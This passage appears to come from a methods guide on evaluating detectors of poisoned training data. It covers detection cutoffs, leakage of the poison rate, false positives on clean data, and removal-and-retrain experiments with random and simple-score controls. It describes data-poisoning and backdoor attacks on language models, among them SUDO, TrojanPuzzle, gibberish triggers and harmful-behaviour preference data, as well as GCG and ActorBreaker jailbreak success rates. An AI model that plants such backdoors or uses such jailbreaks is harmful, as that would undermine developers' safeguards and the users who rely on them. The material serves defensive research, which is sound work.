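Zhao and colleagues report both this best possible F1 and the F1 at GradSentry's own cutoff. With gradients from the model's final layer, they are 99.9% and 99.8%. With gradients from one of the middle layers, they are 95.4% and 18.2%. At 10% poison, a detector that flags everything also gets 18.2%. The middle-layer scores therefore separated poison from clean samples well, but nearly all of that separation was lost at the automatic cutoff.

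GradSentry doesn't need the poison rate to set its cutoff. It smooths the scores into a curve, finds one peak at the low end for clean samples and another at the high end for poison, and puts the cutoff at the lowest point between them. If it doesn't find two clear peaks, it uses a cutoff of 0.7.

The fallback cutoff of 0.7 is itself a tuned number. The best cutoff by F1 was around 0.70 for some of the language models Zhao and colleagues tested and around 0.80 for others, so 0.7 may remove too much clean data on some models.

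A cutoff that adapts to the data can still remove the wrong amount. TraceGuard also adapts its cutoff. When BadCLIP++ poison made up 20% of the data, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data and caught all the poison. When another attack, TokenSwap, poisoned 25% of the data, TraceGuard again caught all the poison but removed half the data, including a third of the clean samples.

Knowing how much data to remove doesn't help if the examples are ranked poorly. Li and colleagues also tried a cutoff set to the true poison rate. When half the data was TokenSwap poison, this cutoff removed half the data and caught 50.8% of the poison, about what random removal would catch. TraceGuard removed the same amount and caught 92.1%.

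#### When the answer leaks into the test

Evaluators sometimes use the true poison rate to set the cutoff in the main test. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* studies poison that makes a model reveal instructions contributed by other users. Its test data has 100 poison samples and 5,040 benign ones, so about 2% is poison. The researchers set each of three anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the data after removing duplicates.

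A real defender wouldn't know that 2% was the right amount, or whether there was any poison at all. Using the true rate gives the detector part of the answer and makes comparisons unfair if other detectors have to choose their own cutoffs.

It also makes precision and recall almost equal. Precision divides the number of true positives by the size of the flagged set, recall divides it by the number of poison samples, and here those two denominators are nearly the same. The best result came from CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like, when it was applied only to the responses. Its precision was 0.369, its recall was 0.388 and its F1 was 0.378, which together give little more information than any one of them.

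The leak helps the detectors' precision, which would be lower if a defender guessed too high. With a budget of 10%, precision could be at most about 20%, though recall might be higher. The test therefore shows that the detectors miss most of the poison when they flag 2% of the data, but not how much they would catch if the defender were willing to remove more. Reporting recall at several budgets would show that.

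The same results show why evaluators should compare precision with chance. On responses, a detector called SIK had precision and recall of 0.020 each, which is what randomly flagging 2% of the data would give. On instructions, a detector called DATE also had a precision of 0.020, but its recall was 0.400.

Many poison samples probably shared the same instructions, so few distinct ones remained after deduplication. DATE flagged about 100 items with 2% precision, so about two were poison. Those two were 40% of the poison, so there were only about five poison items. Catching two out of five is much better than chance, but catching one more or one fewer would change recall by 20 percentage points.

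The researchers also asked a language model to judge the quality of each sample, with no fixed cutoff. It caught 4.1% of the poison with a precision of 1.7%, which means it flagged nearly 5% of the data and did no better than chance either.

### Which clean samples to compare with

The false positive rate depends on which clean samples the evaluator uses. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, for example, tests text from Poison Fountain, a project that feeds corrupted text to web crawlers. The filters behind FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, let through 13.0% of that text.

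Whether the filters appear to catch poison depends on which clean text it is compared with. Poison survived more often than pages from a raw web crawl, of which only 8.7% survived, but most of those pages weren't in English, and the filters remove such pages. Poison survived less often than the raw pages that passed the language check, of which 33.2% survived. But most Poison Fountain text is written like technical documentation, and the filters also remove most real documentation. They kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text in that style and 0.3% of real documentation. In both cases, one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for most of the removals.

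A paired comparison avoids much of this problem by matching each poison sample with its own clean original. The share of poison that survives the filter is 100% minus recall, and the share of clean originals that survives is 100% minus the false positive rate. If the two shares are equal, the filter performs at chance.

The table shows the results of the researchers' paired test for each of three published sets of poison. Each figure is the survival rate of the poison minus that of its clean counterpart, in percentage points. A positive number means that the poison survived at a higher rate than its clean counterpart.

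| Poison | Pairs | Individual filters in sequence | Complete published pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a rare-word trigger | 445 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle, an attack on code completion | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO, a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers | 2,000 | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

The filters treated poison and clean text almost alike. The 3.4-point drop for film reviews came entirely from a filter that removes unpredictable text, and the published pipelines don't use that filter.

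In some cases, poison passed a filter more often than clean text because it looked like better text. SUDO replaces short refusals with fluent answers, and one common set of quality rules is more likely to accept longer documents. On their own, those rules also accepted poisoned TrojanPuzzle files 8 to 10 percentage points more often than the clean originals, though the difference disappeared after the other filters ran.

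These results mean that a developer can't count on ordinary quality filtering to remove these attacks, though the filters may still succeed at the task they were built for, which is selecting good training data. Evaluators should run the same paired test on detectors built to find poisoned data.

### Data with no poison

Many real training sets contain no poison, so an evaluator also needs to know how the detector behaves on clean training sets. Precision and recall don't measure this. Recall is undefined because it divides the poison caught by the total poison, and both are zero. Precision is zero whether the detector flags one sample or the entire dataset, and it is undefined if the detector flags nothing. F1 has the same problem, and AUC and average precision need at least one poison sample.

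The false positive rate can still be used on poison-free data, where it is the share of the data that the detector removes. The evaluator should report it for each poison-free dataset, along with the number of these datasets from which the detector removed nothing.

GradSentry kept an average of 97.17% of the samples across Zhao and colleagues' four poison-free datasets. It kept more than 99% of the samples in three datasets and 89.36% in WebQA, where it had also flagged many clean samples when poison was present.

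Testing a detector only on poisoned data can miss errors it makes on clean data. On the poisoned version of WebQA, GraCeFul flagged no clean samples, which gave it perfect precision. On the poison-free version, it removed almost half the data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clustering-based methods may still put some samples in an abnormal group when every sample is clean.

Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on a mixture of poison-free sources, each of which supplied the same number of samples. TraceGuard removed 20% of the mixture, including 41% of the samples from CC3M, a set of captioned images, but only 6% of those from one of the other sources. When it ran on CC3M alone, it removed 5%. Because the overall rate doesn't show these differences, evaluators should also report the rate for each source.

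A user without labels also may not be able to tell from a detector's removal rate whether there was an attack. TraceGuard removed 5% of the clean CC3M data and 5% of the data poisoned with BadCLIP++.

Anything a detector removes from poison-free data is a false positive by definition, but removing it could still be useful. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studies natural backdoors, which a model can learn from ordinary data when some pattern occurs very often with one label. Its training method removes samples that seem to produce such a pattern, whether or not anyone planted them. A comparison with the true poison set would count each removal of an unplanted sample as a mistake, and only retraining the model can show whether those removals helped.

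## Removing the flagged data and retraining

A removal experiment, which tests whether the attack depended on the flagged samples, has four steps:

1. Train a model on the contaminated data, and measure attack success and clean performance.
2. Run the detector and freeze the flagged set by saving the IDs of its samples.
3. Return to the starting point of step 1 and train again with the same recipe, but without the flagged samples.
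4. Measure attack success and clean performance again in the same way.

The evaluator should freeze the flagged set before seeing any retraining results. Otherwise they could try several cutoffs and report the one that suppressed the attack best, and that result would partly reflect luck.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) is a good example of a complete removal experiment, though it deals with wrong labels instead of poison. It removed samples with suspected wrong labels in 22 test settings and retrained with the original recipe and seed. Test accuracy rose in all 22, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of samples at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points. On correctly labelled data, the method removed at most 1.2% of the samples, and accuracy hardly changed.

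### Two methods from 2018

Retraining without suspicious data goes back to two early backdoor detectors, activation clustering and spectral signatures.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, made retraining part of the detector. They trained a classifier on the untrusted data, recorded the activity of its last hidden layer for each sample, and split each class into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a class without poison, so they needed a way to tell whether either was poison. The most reliable way they found was to train a new model without one cluster and use it to classify the samples in that cluster.

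A model retrained without the flagged samples usually gives the clean ones the label they already had. If the attacker added a trigger to pictures of sixes and labelled them as sevens, the new model will mostly call them sixes. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues divide the number of samples that keep their label by the number that get the most common other label, and treat the cluster as poison if the ratio is below 1. For one class of handwritten digits, the ratio was 0.01 for a poison cluster and 15.18 for a clean one.

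This check shows whether the samples were mislabeled, but not how they affected the first model. It would probably miss correctly labeled poison, because the new model would predict those same labels.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, measured the attack itself before and after removal. They train a network and take its internal representation R(x) of each image x. For each class, they subtract the average representation and find the direction v in which the class varies most. Each image then gets a score:

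score(x) = ((R(x) − class average) · v)²

Poison images share a trigger that the network has learned to rely on, so they should lie far out in this direction. Tran and colleagues remove the highest-scoring images and retrain from random weights. The number they remove is 1.5 times the maximum number of poison images they expect.

In one test, 250 poison images were added to a class of 5,000. Removing the flagged images and retraining cut attack success from 74.20% to 2.00%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92%. The detector had missed 57 of the poison images, but those were too few to keep the backdoor working.

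Spectral signatures can also fail completely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) specified which class contained the 100 poison images and let the method flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poison, while random flagging would have found about 15 poison images. The method is still in use, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026) and, for models of program code, in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

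### What has to stay the same

The second model has to start from the same point in training as the first. That point is random weights for a classifier trained from scratch, and the last checkpoint before the contaminated stage for a fine-tuned language model. Xiao and Aranguri restarted OLMo 2 from that checkpoint for each of their tests. If the evaluator keeps training the poisoned model rather than restarting, the backdoor may survive only because further training removes it slowly. The flagged samples could then look harmless even if they caused the backdoor.

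The training recipe includes the batch size, the learning rate and the rule for when to stop. Reusing the seed gives both models the same initial weights but not the same batches, because removing samples changes which ones are batched together. The two runs will therefore differ a little even if the removed samples had no effect.

The evaluation prompts should be the same before and after retraining, and different from those used to find the flagged samples. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the training data using 150 generated prompts, then measured harmful responses on 120 other prompts from real users, with 100 responses to each. Using separate prompts gives better evidence that the removal changed the behaviour in general and not just on a few known prompts.

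If a language model judges the responses, the judge has to stay the same too. Xiao and Aranguri's judge agreed with a human on 90.6% of the 500 responses they checked. Another judge with a similar error rate could make different mistakes, which would change the measured rate even if the model didn't change.

### Equal epochs or equal steps

Removing samples makes the dataset smaller, so the evaluator can't keep both the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the number of training steps the same. *CHIPS* (2025), a paper on selecting training data, gives the relation between them:

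steps = (samples / batch size, rounded up) × epochs

Suppose the first model trains on 50,000 samples for 10 epochs with a batch size of 100, which takes 5,000 steps. If the detector flags 20% of the data, 10 epochs on the remaining 40,000 samples take 4,000 steps. Training for 5,000 steps would take 12.5 epochs.

If retraining uses the same number of epochs, the model trains on each remaining sample as often as before but trains less overall, which might partly explain a drop in attack success.

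If the model retrains for the same number of steps as before, it sees each remaining sample 25% more often, including any poison the detector missed. Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning depends mainly on how many poison samples the model encounters, not on their share of the data. If repeats of the same sample count towards that number, keeping the steps equal could make a detector look worse than it is.

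Repetition can also affect clean performance. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated a heavily filtered text collection to fill it. When filtering left too little distinct text, the model did worse than one trained for a single pass on a larger, less filtered collection. An evaluator who saw such a drop might wrongly attribute it to the detector removing valuable samples.

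*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics. The researchers trained robot-arm models for a fixed number of steps on datasets of different sizes, so each doubling of the data halved the number of passes over it. They point out that they can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of less training on each example.

For fine-tuning, it is usually better to retrain for the same number of epochs as the original run than for the same number of steps, because a developer who had never collected the flagged samples would probably have made the same number of passes through the rest. A developer who trains to a fixed number of tokens, as is common in pretraining, would use the same number of steps. The choice hardly matters if the detector flags 1% of the data. If it flags 20% or more, it is worth running both, or at least comparing with a model retrained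 after removing the same number of random samples, because the two retrained models can then have the same number of both steps and epochs.

### The share of achievable suppression

A fall in attack success is easier to interpret next to the largest fall that removal could have produced. Oracle removal, which uses the true poison labels to take out all the poison, gives an estimate of that. The share of achievable suppression is:

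(success with no removal − success after removing the flagged set) / (success with no removal − success after oracle removal)

The share is 0% if removing the flagged set does nothing and 100% if it works as well as removing all the poison. In Tran and colleagues' first example, a network trained on clean data misclassified 1.20% of the triggered images as the attacker wanted. The attacker had only added images, so this figure can stand in for the result of removing all the poison. The share is therefore (74.20 − 2.00) / (74.20 − 1.20) = 98.9%.

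| Attack | No removal | Flagged set removed | All poison removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, target "bird" | 74.20% | 2.00% | 1.20% | 98.9% |
| Tran and colleagues, target "cat" | 98.60% | 8.30% | 8.00% | 99.7% |
| Tran and colleagues, target "frog" | 88.80% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 100.2% |
| Li and colleagues, ToxicTextCLIP | 81.16% | 78.98% | 1.55% | 2.7% |

In the "cat" test, a clean model makes nearly as many of the same mistakes, so the 8.30% success rate after removal doesn't show that the backdoor partly survived. The "frog" result is above 100% because of small differences between training runs. The share can also be negative if the attack works better after removal. For ToxicTextCLIP, the figure is approximate because Li and colleagues removed the flagged clean samples along with all the poison.

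The share becomes unstable when the attack is weak, because the denominator is small. If attack success is 12% with no removal, 10% after removing the flagged set and 8% after oracle removal, the share is 50%. If the middle figure were 2 points higher or lower, the share would be 0% or 100%.

An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty. If each of the three success rates varies independently between training runs with a standard deviation of s, then for shares between 0% and 100% the standard deviation of the share is roughly:

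1.2 to 1.4 × s / (success with no removal − success after oracle removal)

If s is 3 points, this is 5 to 6 percentage points for Tran and colleagues' first example, where the denominator is 73 points. If the denominator is 4 points, it is around 100 percentage points, so the share is useless.

It is best to set a minimum denominator in advance and to publish the three success rates along with the share. Averaging shares across attacks is risky because one weak attack can produce an extreme value that outweighs all the others. Adding up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing reduces this problem.

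The share also doesn't include clean performance, so a detector that ruins the model can still score 100%. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that compares training samples with verified ones, and reports attack success, accuracy, the proportion of data removed and how much of that was clean. In one test, the filter cut attack success from 30% to 10% and left accuracy at about 62%. Another filter, Deep k-NN, cut attack success to 20%, but accuracy fell to 56%. A third, EPIC, lowered accuracy by about as much without changing attack success. All of these success rates are multiples of 10%, so the test may have had very few trials.

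### Removing, relabelling or replacing samples

Removal isn't the only way to test a flagged set. The alternatives answer different questions:

| Change to the flagged samples | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove them | Would the model misbehave if it had never seen these samples? |
| Correct their labels | Would it misbehave if the same inputs had come with the right answers? |
| Replace them with clean versions | Would it misbehave if nobody had altered these samples? |
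| Train on them alone | Are these samples enough to cause the behaviour? |

Relabelling can suppress an attack more than removal does, because it also teaches the model the correct behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri relabelled OLMo 2's preference pairs by switching the favoured and rejected responses. Relabelling the 30,000 top-ranked pairs lowered the rate of harmful responses from 7.63% to 1.66%, while removing them lowered it to 2.86%.

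Switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate of harmful behaviour, to 4.96%, while removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.67%. The behaviour had emerged during this stage of training, so switching any large batch of pairs may weaken it. Switching the top-ranked pairs lowered the rate by 3.3 points more than switching random pairs, and removing the top-ranked pairs lowered it by 3.8 points more than removing random pairs.

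Switching the 12,000 top-ranked pairs gave a rate of 6.33%, worse than the 5.16% from switching 12,000 random pairs. Removing the same top-ranked pairs cut the rate to 3.30%, so an evaluator who tested only switching might have decided that a useful ranking was useless.

Relabelling 30,000 pairs also lowered scores on a set of maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%, whether the pairs were top-ranked or random. Removing pairs didn't lower the scores.

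Relabelling is often more useful for repairing a model than for testing a detector. Chen and colleagues gave poisoned digits their original labels and continued training the poisoned model on those samples alone. This took 14 epochs, compared with 80 to train from scratch on the full dataset. Error rates for the ten digits, on clean and poisoned data together, fell from 31–35% to below 2%. The test shows that training on correct labels can undo the backdoor, but it doesn't show what the model would have learned without the poison.

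A real user also has to find the correct labels. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) describes a method that takes them from the predictions of a model trained on the samples that look clean. That model's mistakes become new errors in the training data.

Replacing flagged samples works best when the attacker altered existing samples and the evaluator kept the originals. Putting the originals back keeps the dataset the same size, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between retraining for the same number of epochs and the same number of steps.

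A defender without the originals can try to clean the samples instead. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) ran training images through an image-generating model that removes small changes, and most of the six attacks tested stopped working entirely. Because the whole training set was cleaned, this result evaluates the cleaning method and not any detector's choice of samples.

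Training on the flagged set alone is a useful extra test. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) removed suspicious apps from the training data, switched the labels of those that every detector had flagged, and trained a separate model only on flagged apps. If that model scored below 0.5 AUC on normal test data, the flagged apps showed the reverse of the usual pattern, as mislabelled apps would. According to the paper, this can't confirm that every flagged app had a wrong label.

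A set of samples can be enough to cause a behaviour even if the model would still learn the behaviour without them. For example, if an attacker plants twice as many documents as a backdoor needs, either half should be enough on its own.

### SafeTulu: a test without a true poison set

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran a removal experiment on data that nobody is known to have poisoned. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make it easier for users to jailbreak a language model, that is, to get it to answer harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues looked for the examples responsible in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed 20% of it, about 188,000 examples, and called the rest SafeTulu.

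#### How they scored the samples

Their method, SimpleLoRIF, looks for training examples that would change a model in the same direction as unsafe responses would. It works as follows:

1. Run each example through a small language model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compute the gradient in the last four blocks of the network.
2. Compress the gradient of each layer to a 32 × 32 matrix, then approximate that matrix with two lists of 32 numbers, u and v.
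3. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.
4. Compare a training example with an unsafe response by computing (u · u′) × (v · v′) for each layer and adding up the results, where u′ and v′ belong to the unsafe response.
5. Group the unsafe responses into clusters and score each training example by its average similarity to the members of the closest cluster.

The scores only need to rank the examples, so Reddy and colleagues left out the compute-heavy corrections that similar methods use to estimate the size of each example's effect. Computing the gradients for all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

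They also tested gradient similarity on labeled data, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code. They compared each example with harmful answers from models that had become misaligned after training on the insecure code. The AUC was 0.865 with a Mistral model and 0.604 with a Qwen model. With versions of the two models that hadn't trained on the insecure code, it was 0.431 and 0.552, no better than chance for Mistral and little better for Qwen. The Tulu 3 scores also came from a model without such training, so these results gave little reason to expect those scores to work, and only retraining could show whether they did.

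#### What happened after removal

Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the full data and on SafeTulu, with three training seeds each. They also tried three other ways of removing 20% of the data: at random, by the safety ratings of a language-model judge, and with an earlier gradient method by He, Xia and Henderson. The table shows how often GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request, got an unsafe response.

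| Model | Full data | Random removal | Judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate on every model. The reduction of "up to 22%" that Reddy and colleagues report is relative and corresponds to a fall of about 11 percentage points on Qwen. For the 8B model, removing random samples lowered the rate by 2.0 points, so the choice of samples explains only about 2.7 points of the 4.7-point fall.

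Another attack, ActorBreaker, starts a conversation with innocent questions and steers it towards a harmful request. Training on SafeTulu again gave the lowest attack success rate for all four models, but the rates fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points compared with the full data. Qwen's rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, which could be noise because the full-data average had a standard error of 4.4 points. The agreement across all four models is stronger evidence than the result for any one of them.

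Capability mostly stayed about the same. Qwen's instruction-following score had the largest apparent gain, from 37.2% to 46.1%. But removing random samples raised it to 45.2%, and the full-data score had a standard error of 7.4 points, so the gain probably had little to do with which samples were removed. On a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, refusal rates fell slightly on three models and rose by less than 2 points on Olmo, so the models didn't become safer just by refusing more.

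Reddy and colleagues list a single number of training steps, 2,297. If they used it for every condition, the models trained after a removal saw each remaining example 25% more often. The comparison with random removal would still be fair, because both datasets are the same size.

#### How much to remove

For Llama 3.2 1B, they also varied the amount of data removed:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradient scores |
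|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge did best at 10%, so comparing the methods only at 20% understates how well it can do. With each method at its best setting, gradient scores still do better, but by about 5 points instead of 9.

Removing 40% of the data by gradient score undid the benefit. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter eventually starts removing data that supports safety. Their removal rates fit this explanation. Even when filtering by gradient score removed only 20% of the data overall, it removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests. The removed examples included plain refusals.

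#### What retraining can replace

Tulu 3 has no true poison set, so nobody can compute precision, recall or the share of achievable suppression for SafeTulu. The original model before fine-tuning can't substitute for oracle removal either, because it lacks everything else the model learns from Tulu 3. The retraining result is therefore the main evidence that the scores found samples that matter, and the comparison with random removal is needed to attribute that result to those samples.

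The result applies to the 188,000 examples as a group, and a small fraction of them may have caused most of the harm. Removing smaller sets can help identify that fraction, as it did for OLMo 2. Removing the top 3,000 pairs lowered harmful responses by 2.5 points, the next 9,000 by another 1.8, and the next 18,000 by only 0.4.

Reddy and colleagues noticed patterns in what they removed. In one set of maths problems, for example, the removed examples more often contained error messages from failed Python code. They stress that this doesn't show that the error messages make models less safe. To test that, they propose removing only the examples with error messages, fine-tuning again and checking whether jailbreak success falls.

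## Random removals of equal size and other controls

Attack success can fall after a removal for reasons unrelated to how well the detector chose its samples. The new model is trained on less data. The removal may also take out some poison by luck, or change the balance of classes or sources. Even without a removal, training the same model twice rarely gives exactly the same result. Each explanation has a control, an extra training run that includes the suspected cause without the detector's choice of samples.

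| Possible reason for the fall | Control |
|---|---|
| The model trained on less data | Remove the same number of samples at random |
| The removal took out some poison by luck | Repeat the random removal and count the poison in each draw |
| The balance of classes or sources changed | Remove the same number at random from each class or source |
| Almost any filter would have worked | Remove the same number by a simple score, such as text length |
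| The new training run happened to turn out differently | Train again with nothing removed |

Oracle removal of the same size is another reference point, because it shows the best result one could expect from removing that much data.

### Equal-size random removal

Suppose a training set has N samples, K of them poison, and the evaluator removes m samples at random. The expected number of poison samples in the removal is:

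K × m / N

In the 50,000-sample example, the detector flags 3,165 samples. Removing 3,165 at random takes out about 500 × 3,165 / 50,000 = 32 of the 500 poison samples, while the detector takes out 492. The number in any one random removal varies, with a standard deviation of:

√(m × (K/N) × (1 − K/N) × (N − m) / (N − 1))

Here that is about 5.4, so roughly 95% of random removals take out between 21 and 42 poison samples.

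A random removal shrinks the dataset but leaves the share of poison about the same. The control is still worth running because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that attack success can change with dataset size even when the poisoned share stays fixed.

The formula is also a quick check on published detection counts. *SAGE* reports how many images several filters removed from Tiny ImageNet when it contained 250 poison images from the Bullseye Polytope attack, averaged over 20 runs. The SAGE filter removed 187 images, 126 of them poison. EPIC removed 40,036 images and caught 87 poison images, a recall of 35%. That is slightly worse than chance, since removing 40,036 images at random from the full training set of 100,000 would catch about 100 poison images, and more from a smaller training set.

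Chance affects the results of random removal more when the attack uses few samples. PoisonForge, for example, mixes 10 poison samples with 1,000 clean ones. Removing 20% of that data at random takes out two poison samples on average, but there is about an 11% chance of removing none and a 12% chance of removing four or more. A single random removal could therefore make the control look too weak or too strong, so it is better to draw several and report how much poison each one removed.

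A random removal may stop the attack by itself if it is large enough. If a detector removes 40% of the data, its control removes 40% at random. An attacker who planted 400 of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used would then have about 240 left, which might be too few to create a backdoor.

An evaluator can separate the effect of removing poison from the effect of having less data by removing random clean samples and leaving all the poison in. Li and colleagues did this for MP-Nav, an attack that teaches a model to mistake one concept for another, and attack success fell from 94.33% to 76.00%. In another of their tests, three training runs with nothing removed all gave 94.33%, so the 18-point drop probably came from the missing clean samples rather than from variation between runs. Removing the same number of samples with TraceGuard cut attack success to 0.83%, a much larger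 drop than the loss of data can explain.

#### How many random removals to run

A detector that is no better than random has a 1 / (R + 1) chance of beating all of R random removals. That chance is 25% with three random removals and 5% with 19. Few evaluators have the compute for 19 extra training runs for one attack. Fewer random removals can be enough if the gap between them and the detector is much larger than the differences among them.

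Another option is to run one random removal for each of many attack instances. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* compared flagged and random removals in 22 settings, and the flagged removal gave higher accuracy in all of them. If the choice of samples made no difference and the settings were independent, the chance of all 22 going the same way would be 2 / 2²², or about one in two million.

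*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) tested methods that estimate how much each training sample influenced a model's answer on one test image. For images with no attack, it removed the samples with the highest estimates, trained 20 models on the rest and counted how many misclassified the image. It repeated this 30 times for each of five pairs of classes. For most of the methods, this removal caused clearly more misclassifications than random removal, but for one method, representer point, it caused fewer.

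### Random removal within classes and sources

A detector can beat an ordinary random removal just by finding the class that contains the poison. Suppose the 50,000 samples are pictures in ten classes of 5,000, and the attacker labelled all 500 poison samples "bird". A method that flags 1,000 bird pictures at random will catch about 1,000 × 500 / 5,000 = 100 poison samples, while removing 1,000 pictures at random from the whole dataset would catch about 10. The method catches ten times as many poison samples without being able to distinguish poisoned bird pictures from clean ones.

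Retraining would have the same problem. The new model would be trained on a fifth fewer bird pictures, so it might predict "bird" less often, which could lower attack success even if all the poison were still in the data.

To control for this, an evaluator can remove as many random samples from each class as the detector did. The expected number of poison samples removed is then K × m / N, calculated for each class and summed. This control is especially important when the evaluator tells the detector which class contains the poison, because any method would benefit from that information.

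A random control should also remove the same share of each source as the detector does. Reddy and colleagues' gradient scores removed about 40% of two parts of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests, while their random control would have removed about 20% of each. The comparison therefore can't show whether the scores found particular bad examples or whether thinning out those two parts was enough. Reddy and colleagues could test this by randomly removing the same share of every part as the scores did, then fine-tuning again.

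A detector that only ties with matched random removal may still be useful. If an attacker supplied nearly everything in one source, removing random samples from that source would work about as well as removing the flagged ones, even though the detector had correctly identified the source. It is therefore best to report ordinary random removal too.

For language models, the evaluator may also need to match the amount of text removed, because a detector that flags mostly long documents removes more text than a random removal of the same number of documents.

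### Removal by a simple score

Random removal is a weak control, since a filter with even a slight connection to the attack should beat it. A stronger control is to remove the same number of samples using a score that takes little compute and wasn't designed to find poison. If that works as well as the detector, there isn't much reason to use the detector.

Li and colleagues built a score from image-text similarity and three measures of how close each sample is to others like it. They also tried a simpler method that averaged the six ranks from TraceGuard's measurements and removed the same number of samples as TraceGuard. Across five attacks, attack success was between 23.89% and 100% with the simpler method and at most 3.20% with TraceGuard, so the way TraceGuard combines its measurements made a large difference.

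Comparing a detector with other methods can change how impressive its result looks. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, removing the flagged samples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points, to 90.2%. Removing samples by loss, a very simple score that picks out those the model predicts worst, raised accuracy by about 7 points, to 85.8%.

Confident learning, an established way to find wrong labels, gave 90.3%, which is as good as the new method, even though a smaller share of what it removed was mislabelled (84.6% against 93.7%). An evaluator who ran only the random control would have learned that the new method works, but not that an older one improves the model just as much.

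### Training again with nothing removed

Some attacks vary so much between training runs that a removal can appear to help or hurt when it does neither. Li and colleagues measured the Text-Guided Backdoor attack in two sets of three runs with no data removed, and attack success averaged 34.37% in one set and 26.46% in the other. In a separate test with one run per condition, removing a fixed 5% of the data appeared to raise attack success from 31.14% to 58.86%. The standard deviation between runs in the first set was 12.52 points, so two runs on identical data could plausibly differ by as much as these two did.

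The evaluator therefore needs to train on the full poisoned data more than once in the same experiment as the removals, because a baseline from an earlier test, or from the paper that introduced the attack, may be many points off.

#### The selection trap

Evaluators often keep only the attacks that worked, because removing data can't stop an attack that already failed. This is reasonable, but it means the first training run can't serve as a baseline.

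Suppose an attack works in 60% of training runs on the same poisoned data. An evaluator trains once on each of 100 poisoned datasets and keeps the 60 or so on which the attack worked. Attack success on these is 100%, because that is how the evaluator chose them. If the evaluator trains on the same 60 again with nothing removed, the attack will work on about 36 of them, or 60%. A detector that removed nothing would therefore seem to have cut attack success from 100% to 60%.

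The size of this false effect depends on how much the attack instances differ. If p is the chance that an attack instance works in any one training run, the chance that a kept instance works again is:

average of p² / average of p

| Chance that each attack instance works | Average | Kept instances that fail on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for all of them | 60% | 40% |
| 90% for half, 30% for half | 60% | 25% |
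| 100% for six in ten, 0% for the rest | 60% | 0% |

A success rate averaged over many instances can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to train on the same poisoned dataset several times. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced the attack of that name, did this on CIFAR-10. It notes that a poisoned dataset may work in only some training runs, because the initial weights, the order of the images and the random changes made to them during training all vary. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 10 random combinations of target and poison images, with one poisoned dataset for each combination and eight training runs per dataset. The experiment on the larger ImageNet collection used only one training run per dataset.

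The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use the first run only to choose attack instances, then measure the baseline on new runs. Removing the same number of training examples at random also reveals the problem. In the example above, attack success would fall to about 60% after a random removal too, so the useless detector would show no advantage.

#### Removing samples until the attack stops

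A similar problem arises when a method keeps removing samples and retraining until the attack fails. The method in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* takes one target at a time, repeatedly removing the samples with unusually high influence on it and retraining until the model no longer gives the attacker's answer. The paper acknowledges that this succeeds "tautologically", so the 0% attack success it reports for every analysed target follows from the stopping rule.

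If an attack works in 60% of training runs, a loop that removes only harmless samples would still stop after one round 40% of the time, within three rounds 78% of the time, and within five rounds 92% of the time.

Some of the paper's results may include lucky stops of this kind. In one test, the attacker adapted the poison to evade the method, and the attack worked in 38.1% of cases before any removal. The loop ended after removing an average of only 17.5% of the poison. Removing that much may have been enough to break a weak attack, but some of the models might also have classified the target correctly with nothing removed.

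The paper has better evidence from a backdoor in speech recognition, where many recordings contained the trigger. The loop checked only one recording at a time, but attack success across all of them fell from 100% to 4.7% with one version of the method and 6.5% with another. For an attack with only one target, the evaluator could train on the final dataset several more times and report how often the attack still succeeds.

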